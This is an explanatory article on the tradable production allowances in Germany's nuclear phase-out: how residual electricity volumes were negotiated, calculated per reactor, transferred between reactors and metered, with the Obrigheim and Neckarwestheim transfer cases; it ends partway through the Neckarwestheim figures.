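# Tradable production allowances in Germany's nuclear phase-out, and whether they could phase down AI computing

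## Why Germany limited reactors by output and paid no cash

Germany's nuclear phase-out ended on 15 April 2023, when the country's last three commercial reactors stopped. The plan that started it limited each reactor's output instead of setting closing dates. Under an agreement of June 2000, which parliament turned into law in 2002, each reactor could still produce a fixed amount of electricity, counted from 1 January 2000, after which its operator lost the right to run it. German lawyers call this amount the *Reststrommenge*, or residual volume. For the whole country it came to 2,623 terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a large German reactor produced about 10 or 11 TWh a year. The owners received no cash, but they got time to earn back their investment and could move unused volume from one reactor to another within limits.

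The four utility groups negotiating with the government in early 2000 were RWE, Energie Baden-Württemberg (EnBW), VEBA and VIAG. VEBA and VIAG merged into E.ON that year, and by the signing in 2001 the fourth company was HEW of Hamburg, which soon became part of Vattenfall. The later disputes therefore involve E.ON, RWE, EnBW and Vattenfall. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), RWE owned the two reactors at Biblis and held majority stakes in those at Gundremmingen and Emsland, while E.ON and Vattenfall each owned half of the company that ran Krümmel. The document also traces Vattenfall's ownership to the Swedish state. EnBW had the two reactors at Neckarwestheim.

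### Licences without an end date

The Atomic Energy Act of 1959 made it difficult for any government to close reactors. Authorities issued operating licences without a time limit. They could revoke a licence in certain circumstances, but the state then generally owed the operator monetary compensation. *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016), the full German text of the judgment by the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), describes this history. By the late 1990s nuclear power supplied 30 to 35 per cent of German electricity, so the sums at stake were large.

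Lawyers agreed that parliament could stop licensing new reactors, but disagreed about what it would take to shut down existing ones (Gille, 2002, *The Kernkraftwerk Biblis-A Decision of the Federal Constitutional Court*). The dispute was over the owners' constitutional right to property.

The Social Democrats resolved to abandon nuclear power in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, but they remained in opposition at the federal level for another twelve years. The federal government had a long dispute with the states that Social Democrats governed, because states supervise reactors on the federation's behalf. The companies began to fear for investments worth billions. Talks in 1993 led to agreement that existing reactors should have limited lives, but never got to how long those lives should be. Wieland (2007) gives the fullest account of this period in *Rechtsprobleme der Strommengenübertragung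 Gemäß § 7 Abs. 1b bis 1d AtGesetz*, a legal opinion for the federal environment ministry.

The Social Democrats and the Greens won a majority in the 1998 election. Their coalition agreement of 20 October 1998 set out a phase-out in three steps. The government would first amend the Act quickly, then invite the utilities to reach a consensus if possible, and then pass a statute putting time limits on the licences "without compensation". The quick amendment never went beyond a ministry draft because the government could not agree on it. The utilities threatened to claim billions in compensation if the government proceeded by statute alone.

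### From the chancellor's first meeting to the working group

In December 1998 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder met the heads of the four groups. By Wieland's account, an exchange at that first meeting shaped everything afterwards. The company heads accepted that the decision to end nuclear power was for politicians to make. In return, Schröder agreed that the government would protect their existing investments and held out the prospect that the reactors could keep running for an adequate time.

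Turning this into a text took another eighteen months. In June 1999 the economics minister, Werner Müller, proposed fixing the operating lives in a public-law contract, which would bind the state and the companies, instead of a statute. Both sides resisted, and the idea raised constitutional doubts. The parties no longer discussed it when they met the chancellor again on 22 June. On 4 February 2000 Schröder set up the small working group that produced the agreement. It was led by Frank-Walter Steinmeier, the head of the chancellor's office, and included the state secretaries of the economics and environment ministries and one representative from each company.

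The government and the companies argued over reactor lifetimes until the end of the negotiations. Legal experts had told the government that even a total life of under 30 years would survive in court, while the companies insisted on 35, according to *Auswirkungen der Vereinbarung über den Ausstieg aus der Atomenergie auf die Energiepolitik* (2000), a report by the government of Schleswig-Holstein, a northern state with three reactors. The two sides settled on 32 years from the start of commercial operation and converted the remaining time into an amount of electricity.

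The state government would have liked a faster exit and thought one was legally possible. It still preferred the deal because a statute passed without the companies' consent would have been under threat from court rulings for years. That threat largely explains why the government bargained.

### Output instead of dates

The idea of limiting reactors by output came up in the talks after Müller's contract had failed. It appealed to the operators because a reactor stopped for repairs or by a regulator's order would use up calendar time but none of the electricity it was still allowed to generate (its residual volume). Wieland takes this explanation from Gerald Hennenhöfer, who initialled the agreement for VIAG, so it is good evidence of what the companies wanted.

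Brunsbüttel, one of the smaller reactors, had a residual volume of 47.67 TWh. Schleswig-Holstein's state government converted this into 7.1 years of uninterrupted running at full load, or about 6.7 TWh a year. If the reactor stood still for a year, the volume rule let its owners produce that electricity a year later, whereas with a fixed closing date they would have permanently lost up to 6.7 TWh. The state government warned that 7.1 years was only a rough guide because any interruption would delay the closure.

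The companies had reason to worry about regulators. Between 1994 and 1997 the environment ministry of the state of Hesse, then under Social Democrats and Greens, prepared several orders to shut RWE's reactor Biblis A provisionally. Each time the federal ministry, under a conservative government, blocked the order with a formal directive. In March 1999 the new federal government withdrew those directives, as Gille recounts. A month later the government of Hesse changed too, and the disputes continued with the roles reversed. Fixed closing dates would have let an unfriendly regulator speed up the phase-out by keeping reactors idle. Under an output limit, idle time did not use up a reactor's allowance, though it still cost the owner money.

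In exchange, the government gave up certainty about when the last reactor would close, because it capped total output without setting an end date. It seems to have accepted this partly because of the trading rules. Wieland reports that it expected owners to close some reactors early and transfer their remaining production allowances to others, which would lower the overall risk.

### What each side gave

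In the opening paragraph of the agreement (Bundesregierung 2000), the companies "respect" the federal government's decision to end nuclear power in an orderly way, while both sides keep their different opinions of the technology. The companies accepted the residual volumes and took note that the government intended to ban new reactors. They also agreed to build interim stores for spent fuel at or near the power stations, to send no fuel for reprocessing after 1 July 2005, and to review each reactor's safety in full every ten years. RWE withdrew a damages suit over Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor that the courts had stopped, and received a volume that it could use at other reactors.

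For its part, the government mostly promised not to take certain actions. It guaranteed operators "undisturbed operation" for the remaining life of the reactors, as long as they complied with nuclear law. It would not initiate changes to the safety standard or the safety philosophy behind it. It also would not initiate one-sided measures that discriminated against nuclear power, expressly including measures in tax law. The one agreed exception was an increase in the operators' compulsory liability cover to five billion marks. A group of three company and three government representatives was to review the arrangement about once a year.

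In the agreement, both sides "proceed on the assumption" that it and its implementation will not lead to compensation claims between them. Wieland argues that this was not a waiver, because the wording is not clear enough to give up a claim. Company directors would also have run risks under company law by giving up claims of that size, so Wieland would want stronger evidence before concluding that they intended to.

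The owners got time to keep running their reactors instead of cash. In their reasons for the bill that became the 2002 Act, the coalition's members of parliament wrote that 32 years of operation would let the owners recover their investment and make a reasonable profit. They based this partly on the deal itself, which both the government and the companies believed was commercially tolerable for the companies. The companies' consent therefore made a lawsuit less likely and gave the government an argument for its defence if one came anyway.

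The expectation proved correct, at least for the original agreement. E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall later challenged parliament's 2011 changes in the Federal Constitutional Court, but not the 2002 phase-out decision.

### Why the "2002 consensus" carries several dates

The negotiators initialled the agreement on 14 June 2000. The chancellor, two ministers and the heads of the companies signed it on 11 June 2001, when a draft of the amending law already existed. This timing is consistent with a clause under which the companies concluded the agreement on the basis that the new law would carry out its contents, and could discuss the draft before the cabinet took it up.

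Sources date the agreement to different points in this sequence. *Der Atomausstieg*, a legal dissertation by Schneehain (2005), dates it to 11 June 2001. *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants*, a page from BASE, the federal office that kept the record of the volumes, gives the same date less exactly. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International put the deal in 2002, the year of the statute. The agreement's own title gives the date as June 2000. Calling the bargain "the 2000 agreement" and the law "the 2002 Act" keeps the two apart.

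| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 June 2000 | Negotiators initial the agreement |
| 11 June 2001 | Government and company heads sign it |
| 14 December 2001 | The Bundestag, the lower house, passes the bill |
| 1 February 2002 | The Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, concludes its consultations |
| 22 April 2002 | Date of the 2002 Act, in force from 27 April |
| December 2010 | A new majority adds further volume, worth 8 or 14 years per reactor |
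| 31 July 2011 | After the Fukushima accident, parliament cancels the addition and sets closing dates |
| 6 December 2016 | The Constitutional Court upholds most of the 2011 law but demands a settlement for stranded volume |
| 15 April 2023 | The last three reactors close |

*Last hurdle taken for Act on phasing out nuclear power* (2002), from the Federal Ministry for the Environment, is the source for the step of 1 February 2002. *Germany's Energiewende*, a country profile by the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's international body, is the source for the Act's entry into force.

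### A gentlemen's agreement

The 2000 agreement was not legally a contract. In a glossary issued at the time, the environment ministry called it a political agreement, "a so-called gentlemen's agreement", and the government had already rejected the binding form that Müller proposed. Wieland applies the ordinary test of whether the parties meant to create claims enforceable in court, and concludes that they did not. Some lawyers have nonetheless called it a contract, including Hennenhöfer in an opinion he co-wrote for the economics ministry in 2006, when companies were asking for permission to move volume to older reactors. Wieland was writing for the rival ministry in the same dispute, so neither opinion is disinterested, but the Constitutional Court supports Wieland's view.

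The Court had taken up the question in a case about the Biblis A reactor, which it decided on 19 February 2002, after the last parliamentary step but before the date of the Act. In a declaration to RWE, the operator, annexed to the agreement, the federal environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium) restated its view that the reactor needed safety upgrades if it was to run for several more years. It also promised to tell RWE by the end of August whether the reactor could run safely until the upgrades were in place. The government of Hesse, which supervised the reactor, was not involved and complained that the federation was bypassing it by dealing directly with the operator.

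The majority of the judges rejected the complaint. They held that the federation would have infringed Hesse's powers only through an act towards RWE that was legally binding or equivalent to a binding act, and they considered the declaration a political statement of intent. They wrote that no reasonable person would "tie a rope" to it. The phrase refers to that annex, though people sometimes apply it to the whole agreement.

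Two judges, Udo Di Fabio and Rudolf Mellinghoff, dissented. They thought the content mattered more than the legal form, so the federation was already executing the law when it negotiated with a single operator about how that operator would run a particular reactor. They added that a political commitment can become irreversible in practice, and that the federation should have heard Hesse before making one. Gille agreed with the dissenters that publicity can give such a promise real force, and saw a drawback in the majority's view, since companies have less reason to bargain for official commitments of this kind if they bind nobody.

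Even a binding contract with the government could not have committed the Bundestag or the Bundesrat. A new majority, or the same one, could amend the Atomic Energy Act at any time, including to allow nuclear power again. The residual volumes had legal force because parliament had written them into the Act, and they would keep it only until parliament changed those provisions.

The 2000 agreement held for some years. The Christian Democrats and Social Democrats who formed a coalition in 2005 disagreed about nuclear power, so they wrote into their coalition agreement that the 2000 agreement and the rules based on it could not change. The government elected in 2009 had no such constraint. In 2010 it gave the reactors extra volume and attached a tax on nuclear fuel, which the World Nuclear Association says was designed to take half of the operating profit. Parliament withdrew the extra volume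 in 2011 but kept the tax, which ran until the end of 2016 despite a promise to the companies in 2000 against this sort of measure. The Constitutional Court declared the tax void in 2017 because the state may not invent new kinds of tax, as the case comment *Second Win For the Nuclear Industry in Germany Shatters Legal Design* (2017) describes.

In 2016 the Court held that the volumes were not property in their own right but shared in the constitutional protection of the power stations. Parliament could take back the extra volume granted in 2010 without paying for it, but owed owners a settlement for investments they had made in reliance on that volume. Without a settlement, it could not leave RWE and Vattenfall unable to use substantial parts of their 2002 volumes. The judges gave special weight to the companies' trust in those volumes. Parliament missed the deadline for a remedy, and the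 Federal Constitutional Court (2020) found that the violation continued.

By the end of the phase-out, the volumes no longer determined when a reactor closed. In December 2022 parliament let Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2 run three and a half months past their closing date, until 15 April 2023. BASE notes that the extension applied regardless of how much electricity they had generated or transferred.

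## How each reactor's allowance was calculated, transferred and metered

Until parliament added closing dates in 2011, a single figure limited each German reactor: the residual volume printed next to its name in Annex 3 of the Atomic Energy Act. The negotiators set out their method in less than a page of the first annex to the agreement, the Bundesumweltministerium's *Reststrommengen (netto) für die einzelnen KKW*. For each reactor they

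1. counted the time left, to the day, from 1 January 2000 until the end of its 32nd year of commercial operation;
2. averaged its five highest yearly outputs between 1990 and 1999, which gave a reference amount;
3. raised the reference amount by 5.5 per cent;
4. multiplied the result by the time left.

In one line:

> residual volume = (32 years − years run by 1 January 2000) × average of the five best years, 1990–1999 × 1.055

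All the outputs are net, meaning the electricity left for the grid after the power station has covered its own needs.

### From a start date to a volume

Emsland, one of the three reactors that ran until 2023, is an example. The bill that became the 2002 Act, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur geordneten Beendigung der Kernenergienutzung* (2001), dates the start of Emsland's commercial operation to 20 June 1988. By 1 January 2000 the reactor had run for about 11.5 years, which left 20.5 of its 32 years. Its allowance was 230.07 TWh, or 11.24 TWh for each remaining year. Removing the 5.5 per cent addition gives 10.65 TWh, which should be the average annual output of Emsland's five best years in the 1990s.

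The example works backwards to the reference amount because the negotiators published only the total of these amounts, 160.99 TWh a year for all the reactors in operation. Repeating the calculation for each of the 19 reactors gives reference amounts that add up to 161.0 TWh, so the published dates, volumes and formula are consistent.

The table below lists the reactors by age, with their statutory start dates and volumes. The time left follows from the start date, and the last column is the volume divided by the time left.

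| Reactor | Start of commercial operation | Years left on 1 January 2000 | Residual volume (TWh) | TWh per year left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obrigheim | 1 April 1969 | 3.0 (special rule) | 8.70 | 2.9 |
| Stade | 19 May 1972 | 4.4 | 23.18 | 5.3 |
| Biblis A | 26 February 1975 | 7.2 | 62.00 | 8.7 |
| Neckarwestheim 1 | 1 December 1976 | 8.9 | 57.35 | 6.4 |
| Biblis B | 31 January 1977 | 9.1 | 81.46 | 9.0 |
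| Brunsbüttel | 9 February 1977 | 9.1 | 47.67 | 5.2 |
| Isar 1 | 21 March 1979 | 11.2 | 78.35 | 7.0 |
| Unterweser | 6 September 1979 | 11.7 | 117.98 | 10.1 |
| Philippsburg 1 | 26 March 1980 | 12.2 | 87.14 | 7.1 |
| Grafenrheinfeld | 17 June 1982 | 14.5 | 150.03 | 10.4 |
| Krümmel | 28 March 1984 | 16.2 | 158.22 | 9.7 |
| Gundremmingen B | 19 July 1984 | 16.5 | 160.92 | 9.7 |
| Gundremmingen C | 18 January 1985 | 17.0 | 168.35 | 9.9 |
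| Grohnde | 1 February 1985 | 17.1 | 200.90 | 11.8 |
| Philippsburg 2 | 18 April 1985 | 17.3 | 198.61 | 11.5 |
| Brokdorf | 22 December 1986 | 19.0 | 217.88 | 11.5 |
| Isar 2 | 9 April 1988 | 20.3 | 231.21 | 11.4 |
| Emsland | 20 June 1988 | 20.5 | 230.07 | 11.2 |
| Neckarwestheim 2 | 15 April 1989 | 21.3 | 236.04 | 11.1 |
| **19 reactors** | | **14.8 (weighted by output)** | **2,516.05** | **169.8** |
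| Mülheim-Kärlich | not running | | 107.25 | |
| **Total** | | | **2,623.30** | |

The totals are from the 2000 agreement. The bill's totals are 0.01 TWh higher because of rounding. Lexmea's *Atomgesetz*, an online edition of the Act, lists the same volumes and start dates.

For the whole fleet, 160.99 × 1.055 is 169.8 TWh a year, and 2,516.05 TWh is 14.8 years of output at that rate. The unweighted average of the reactors' remaining years is lower, about 13.5, because the younger reactors were also larger. Mülheim-Kärlich produced nothing in the 1990s, so its 107.25 TWh cannot have come from the formula. It added the equivalent of seven and a half months of the whole fleet's output.

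The negotiators gave Obrigheim, the oldest reactor, a transition period until the end of 2002 because it would have reached 32 years of operation on 1 April 2001, before the Act existed. Its allowance of 8.70 TWh is consistent with three full years of generation at 2.9 TWh a year. The ordinary rule would have left it with about 3.6 TWh.

### How strict the allocation was

Otto Majewski, head of the utility Bayernwerk and president of the industry association Deutsches Atomforum, announced that the companies had achieved their aim of continuing to use the reactors on economically acceptable terms. He added that the government could have done lasting harm to the reactors' operation. In *Strahlendes Ende*, the anti-nuclear campaigner Stay (2000) called this the most honest comment of the day. Stay thought that the 32 years Chancellor Schröder had announced came from creative arithmetic. The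 volumes would last nearly 35 years on average, Stay wrote, which was what the companies had asked for at the start.

Stay had several complaints about the formula, and the published numbers make it possible to check most of them.

The baseline used the five best years out of ten, so it left out years when a reactor was shut down for long repairs. Suppose a reactor produced 10 TWh in each of five good years and 8 TWh in each of five bad ones. It averaged 9 TWh a year, but the formula credits it with 10, and with 10.55 after the uplift. If it had 15 years left and kept averaging 9 TWh, its allowance would last 17.6 years. The agreement gives no ten-year averages, so the size of this effect across the fleet can't be calculated from it. The effect can only have favoured the owners, since the average of the best five years is never below the average of all ten.

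Even so, some reactors had a fairly tight limit. Brunsbüttel's volume came to 5.2 TWh for each remaining year, well below the roughly 6.7 TWh it would generate in a year at full load. Its best years in the 1990s had evidently been mediocre. If the owners ran it better than before, they would use up the volume well before its 32 years were over.

The 5.5 per cent uplift added about 131 TWh across the 19 reactors, more than the entire volume for Mülheim-Kärlich. In the agreement, the federal government and the companies justified it by citing continuing technical improvements, power increases at individual reactors, and changes in the reserves that reactors had to hold back to stabilise the grid. Those changes were partly due to the opening of the electricity market. If output rose by 5.5 per cent, the uplift gave the owners no extra time. If output stayed at the level of the five best years,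 the uplift gave Emsland 1.1 more years but Stade only three months, because it applied only to the time a reactor had left, and Stade had less.

Stay also objected that the 32 years began with commercial operation and excluded the trial operation before it, which had lasted up to a year and a half at some reactors. The annexes support this. A list of safety reviews from the federal environment ministry gives 1977 as the year Isar 1 went into service, but its statutory start date is 21 March 1979, so at least 14 months of operation did not count.

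These points add up to less than Stay's headline figure. The 400-day year seems to stretch all 32 years, whereas the formula affected only the time after 1999. If the fleet had repeated its best-years average of 160.99 TWh, the full 2,623.30 TWh would have lasted 16.3 years instead of 14.8, giving an average life of about 33.5 years. An average life of 35 years would have required yearly output to fall to about 147 TWh, some 8 per cent below that average. A run of bad years could easily have caused this, and a smaller fall would be enough if trial operation is counted. But in 2000 one could reasonably expect an average life anywhere from the official 32 years up to 35.

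The dispute over years also matters less than it seems, because the volume stayed the same however long an owner took to use it. Taking 35 years instead of 32 produced no more electricity and roughly no more spent fuel, though people nearby had to live with the reactor for three more years. The Greens, who had wanted 30 years, found this hard to explain to supporters. Their parliamentary leader, Kerstin Müller, had said in April 2000 that the last reactor would close in 18 years. Two months later the formula gave Neckarwestheim 2 more than 21 years, before any transfers.

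The government also had to defend the allocation against the charge that it took too much from the owners. Its draft of July 2001, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur geordneten Beendigung der Kernenergienutzung* (2001), has the same title as the later bill but explains this point at more length. Besides the argument about recovering the investment, the draft pointed out that ageing reactors tend to need more upkeep and refitting after that time, and that early closure would spare the owners some of this expense. The government saw no reason to judge the position of part-owners differently if they had not taken part in the negotiations.

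The volumes were a real restriction compared with licences that had no end date, but they were generous compared with the total life of under 30 years that the government's lawyers thought it could impose. The owners got a larger volume than a plain reading of "32 years" suggests, and they could decide which reactors would use much of it.

### Who could move volume where

The transfer rules are in section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, in paragraphs 1a to 1d. Under paragraph 1a, the right to generate electricity ends without an order from any authority once the volume, adjusted for any transfers, is used up. According to the official reasons for the Bundestag bill, an operator who kept generating would commit a crime under the Criminal Code. The operator keeps the permissions it needs to look after the reactor while it is shut down.

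Paragraph 1b lets owners move all or part of a reactor's volume, and treats three cases differently.

| Transfer | What the owner needs |
|---|---|
| To a reactor that started commercial operation later (old-to-new) | Notice to the authority within a week of fixing the transfer |
| To a reactor that started earlier (new-to-old) | Consent of the environment ministry, in agreement with the Chancellery and the economics ministry |
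| To a reactor that started earlier, when the newer one closes for good | No consent, but the owner must have applied to decommission the newer reactor |

Transfers from older to newer reactors did not need the authority's approval. According to the official reasons, a transfer took place through a contract between two companies or, within a single company, through a management decision. Section 7 sets no price for volume, so buyers and sellers could agree on any price. Under a separate rule in paragraph 1d, RWE could use Mülheim-Kärlich's volume only at certain named reactors.

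The 2000 agreement had left transfers from newer to older reactors to the monitoring group, in which the companies held three of the six seats. The Act reduced the companies' influence by giving the decision to three government offices. It listed no criteria for consent, and the companies and the ministry argued over this when the first applications came in.

The Act also dropped the agreement's size test. In 2000 the parties had agreed that volume would in principle move from older to newer reactors and from smaller to larger ones, but under the Act only the start date counts. Brunsbüttel started commercial operation nine days after Biblis B. An owner could therefore move volume from Biblis B to the much smaller Brunsbüttel by sending a notice, but a transfer the other way needed the environment ministry's consent and the agreement of two other offices.

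A terawatt-hour lasts longer in a small reactor than in a large one. Stade's 23.18 TWh was enough for about 4.4 years at Stade but only two years at Emsland. A transfer from a small old reactor to a large new one therefore left total output unchanged but reduced the total years of reactor operation in Germany. Moving 10 TWh from Emsland to Stade would have turned less than eleven months of operation into almost two years. In the July draft, the government assured critics that transfers would not increase the average life of 32 years per reactor. That is right for a typical old-to-new transfer, but the date rule alone did not guarantee it.

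### The economic reason

The agreement gives a purely economic reason for the preferred direction of transfers. The federal government and the companies wanted to use the flexibility to move volume from less profitable reactors to more profitable ones, and "therefore" from older to newer and from smaller to larger. The bill repeats the economic argument that the companies could agree among themselves on the remaining reactor lives that best suited their business and the economy.

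In 2000 they had good reason to want this. The electricity market had just opened to competition, prices were falling, and small reactors with large staffs could no longer compete. The environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, joked that Stade and Obrigheim were still on the grid only because he was minister, meaning that their owners needed them as bargaining chips. The business daily Financial Times Deutschland, which Stay quotes, wrote that no utility objected to closing outdated reactors and that the newer ones could then produce cheap electricity almost until the middle of the century.

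The Act set no final date, so transferred allowances could have kept a reactor running until 2045, but not many reactors at once. Neckarwestheim 2 would have needed roughly 260 TWh on top of its own volume. No other reactor had an allowance that large, so the owner would have had to transfer the whole allowance of one large reactor and part of another's.

In October 2000 E.ON and RWE announced that they would close several power stations, including Stade. Trittin took this as proof that the agreement was working. Marsen (2000), in *Eon macht das Licht aus*, disagreed, noting that Germany had about 10,000 megawatts of surplus capacity and that the list also included almost a dozen gas and coal plants. A spokesman for a shareholders' association called the closures plain business economics. That explanation is convincing, since no phase-out law forced anyone to close a gas plant. But the transfer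 rules made closing Stade early less costly, because its owners could use its remaining volume at other reactors. If the volume had been tied to Stade, they would have lost whatever was left when it closed, and might have kept a poor reactor running to avoid the loss.

### The safety reason

In parliament, safety became a prominent argument for restricting the direction of transfers. According to the reasons attached to the bill, the restriction would ensure that companies did not improve their business at the expense of safety. The same sentence mistakenly states that the law in principle excludes transfers from "old to new", which the law in fact allows. Wieland points out that the drafters obviously meant "new to old". The July draft has the same mistake, so it went unnoticed through at least two months of official editing.

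When the Bundestag passed the bill, three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it also adopted a resolution on the reactors' production allowances. Parliament considered the allowances a suitable way to respond to general risks such as terrorism and ageing, even where these posed no acute danger, because owners could shut down older reactors early and transfer their remaining allowances to other reactors.

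Wieland's opinion for the environment ministry collects the evidence that newer reactors were safer, some of which is indirect. For example, the supplier's engineering work rose from about one million hours for Biblis A in 1970 to about 3.8 million for Grafenrheinfeld in 1976, because the authorities demanded more safety functions and more proof that they worked. More hours do not necessarily make a reactor safer, but in this case they reflect stricter requirements.

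The evidence on aircraft is more direct. In October 2001 the Reactor Safety Commission, an expert body that advises the ministry, reported that German reactors were not equally protected. Those that received their first construction permit after 1973 had to withstand the accidental crash of a fast military jet at 774 kilometres an hour, which also gave them basic protection against many civil aircraft. Older reactors had less protection, to varying degrees. The commission's standard covered only accidental crashes, but the president of the Federal Office for Radiation Protection told parliament that newer reactors were also better protected against deliberate ones. In the last standardised series, which included Isar 2, the thick outer walls covered the auxiliary building as well as the reactor building.

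The evidence on ageing was weaker. Hesse's environment ministry, which supervised Biblis, told the parliamentary hearing that operating experience gave no sign that ageing had reduced safety.

Wieland adds a legal argument that does not depend on ageing. When an authority licensed a new reactor, it could require a thicker wall, because nobody had a right to a licence. Once the reactor was running, the authority could order improvements only if they were technically feasible and their cost to the owner was reasonable. Important parts of an old design therefore stayed as they were, even under a conscientious operator. Moving electricity production to a newer reactor improved safety in a way the state could not have ordered at the older one.

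This supports the rule as a rough guide for the fleet, but it does not show that the newer reactor was safer in every case. Biblis B and Brunsbüttel started only nine days apart, which gave no indication of which was safer. Still, nobody could dispute a start date. Comparing the safety of individual reactors, which the Act left to the ministries for transfers from newer to older reactors, turned out to be much harder.

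### Meters, auditors and a public register

A reactor's right to run now depended on a meter reading, so the bill regulated the meter in some detail. The July draft had required a calibrated meter and a correct reading. By September the bill required the meter to be officially approved as well as calibrated, and banned the use of any other. The operator also had to install, connect and maintain the meter so that it measured correctly and others could read it reliably.

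The checks followed a fixed rhythm:

- Every month, the operator reported the previous month's output to the Federal Office for Radiation Protection. BASE later took over this task.
- Once a year, an independent expert organisation checked the meter, including its counting mechanism and its seals.
- Also once a year, an auditor checked and certified the year's output, within a month.
- The operator had to pass on the certificates within a month of receiving them, and report any transfer within a week.

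The count had begun long before the Act came into force, so no operator gained extra volume from the delay in parliament. The operators' first monthly report therefore had to come with an audited figure for all the electricity they had generated in the 28 months to the end of April 2002.

The authority normally published figures once a year in the Federal Gazette, the government's official journal, showing how much each reactor had generated, how much its owner had transferred, and how much was left. When a reactor had less than six months to go, the authority published its output every month. Anyone could therefore estimate when a reactor would close, even though the law contained no date. According to the official reasons for the law, publication would help calm the conflict over nuclear power, and a voluntary promise to report would not have been enough because the end of nuclear power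 in Germany depended on these figures.

Operators who failed to measure, certify or report properly faced fines, and generating more than the allowed volume was a crime. The system relied a good deal on the operators, who took the readings and, according to BASE, also commissioned the experts who checked the meters. Sealed meters, outside auditors and published totals together served as the safeguard. Oversight was easier because the authority had to follow only 19 reactors, each of which sent a large and easily measurable amount of electricity into the grid.

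The administrative effort was small. In the July draft, the government expected the radiation protection office to process the monthly reports without additional staff. For the office's other new tasks under the law, such as deciding on special permits, it allowed for at most half a post, funded by fees. BASE published the annual report for 2022 in the Federal Gazette on 17 April 2023, two days after the last three reactors closed.

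## Obrigheim and Neckarwestheim 1: moving volume from newer to older reactors

The Act discouraged transfers from newer reactors to older ones, but EnBW applied for one within five months of it taking effect. The government allowed a little over a third of the volume EnBW requested. Later requests to the environment ministry for transfers in this direction all failed. The companies and the ministry disagreed about what counted as a good reason for consent.

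### Obrigheim: 5.5 TWh instead of 15

Obrigheim, the oldest reactor in Germany, had nearly used up its allowance by the autumn of 2002. *Germany* (2002), an article in Nuclear Monitor, the newsletter of the anti-nuclear group WISE, reported that 1.02 TWh remained in early October and equated this with 80 days of operation. But a 340-megawatt reactor would need about 125 days at full power to generate that much, which fits the closure then expected for early 2003.

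On 26 September, four days after a federal election that kept the Social Democrats and Greens in power, EnBW applied to move 15 TWh from Neckarwestheim 2 to Obrigheim. At 2.9 TWh a year, the rate used to set Obrigheim's original allowance, the transfer would have let the reactor run for just over five more years, past the next election, due in 2006.

EnBW's chairman, Gerhard Goll, defended the request in a company statement (EnBW, *Gerhard Goll*, 2002). Obrigheim already had a working store for spent fuel, and Goll doubted that the stores planned at other sites would open by 2005. Using Obrigheim's store would serve a main aim of the 2000 agreement, which was to avoid transporting spent fuel. Goll also argued that only coal-fired power stations could replace the reactor at that time, and that extensive upgrades had resolved the objections to its age.

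Goll's last argument was that taking volume from the youngest reactor would reduce "the overall duration of operation" of nuclear power in Germany. The last reactor would indeed have closed earlier, because Neckarwestheim 2 would have lost about 1.4 years. But the same electricity would have kept Obrigheim running for another 5.2 years, so the two reactors' combined operating time would have increased by almost four years.

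EnBW also relied on a promise from Chancellor Schröder. A government spokesman admitted that Schröder had agreed, around the time of the 2000 agreement, to let Obrigheim close later, and Nuclear Monitor reported that the industry would otherwise have refused to sign. DW's *Coalition Deal in Danger at Green Party Congress* (2002) reported that he had promised six more years, while Goll spoke of five, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A spokesman for Jürgen Trittin, the Green environment minister, denied that Trittin had known of the promise, but people involved in the negotiations told the press that he had.

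The request came up while the two parties were negotiating a new coalition. They argued about Obrigheim for more than seven hours, and the Greens' leader, Fritz Kuhn, said afterwards that the coalition had been on the edge of disaster. The Greens wanted to be sure that the reactor would close before the next election, while Schröder's party wanted to honour at least part of the promise. On 14 October the environment ministry announced a compromise that let EnBW move 5.5 TWh from Philippsburg 1 to Obrigheim, enough for about two more years.

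Philippsburg 1 had started eleven years after Obrigheim, so the transfer was still from a newer reactor to an older one. DW reported that Philippsburg 1 would close a year earlier in return, but at its output in the following years, 5.5 TWh was closer to ten months of generation. Using Philippsburg 1 instead of Neckarwestheim 2 had an advantage for the Greens, whether or not they chose it for this reason. Philippsburg 1 was due to close by about 2012, so the earlier closure that offset Obrigheim's extension would come roughly a decade sooner than at Neckarwestheim 2.

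The Greens in Baden-Württemberg, who had campaigned against Obrigheim since the early 1980s, still feared that EnBW would find a way to keep the reactor going beyond 2005, for example by running it at lower power or asking for another transfer. Trittin therefore obtained a contract in which EnBW accepted 15 November 2005 as the latest closing date. The US consulate in Frankfurt described this in a cable, available as Scoop's *Cablegate*, and reported that the state party was relieved. For this one reactor, the government had added a fixed closing date to the output limit, which the companies had avoided in 2000.

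Obrigheim used up its volume first and closed on 11 May 2005, six months before the contractual date. According to Bredberg, Hutter and colleagues (2009), in *Statusbericht zur Kernenergienutzung in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 2008*, a report by the Federal Office for Radiation Protection, the reactor had generated 14,199.89 gigawatt-hours since January 2000. That is exactly its original 8,700 plus the 5,499.89 transferred from Philippsburg 1.

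The coalition let the country's oldest reactor run for two more years but, as Trittin emphasised, kept total nuclear output unchanged. Nuclear Monitor reported that parts of the plant did not match the licensed drawings, and the government was still investigating whether this had broken the law. Greenpeace warned that the extension would make it hard for the government to refuse other requests.

### Neckarwestheim: closing both reactors in 2017

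On 21 December 2006, EnBW next asked to move 46.9 TWh from Neckarwestheim 2 to Neckarwestheim 1, the older and smaller reactor next to it. EnBW (2006) estimated that the older reactor would gain about eight years and the newer one would lose about five, so both would close in 2017.

This can be checked with the official output figures. In the table, each reactor's annual output is assumed to stay at its 2006 level.

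| | Neckarwestheim 1 | Neckarwestheim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume left at the end of 2006 | 14.96 TWh | 162.63 TWh |
| Output in 2006 | 6.18 TWh | 10.88 TWh |
| Years left without the transfer | 2.4 | 15.0 |
| Years left with the transfer | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Change | +7.6 | −4.3 |

The two closing dates do fall close together, at the end of 2016 and in the summer of 2017. EnBW seems to have rounded both changes up, which hardly affects the difference between them. With the transfer, the same amount of electricity would have lasted the two reactors 20.6 reactor-years instead of 17.4.

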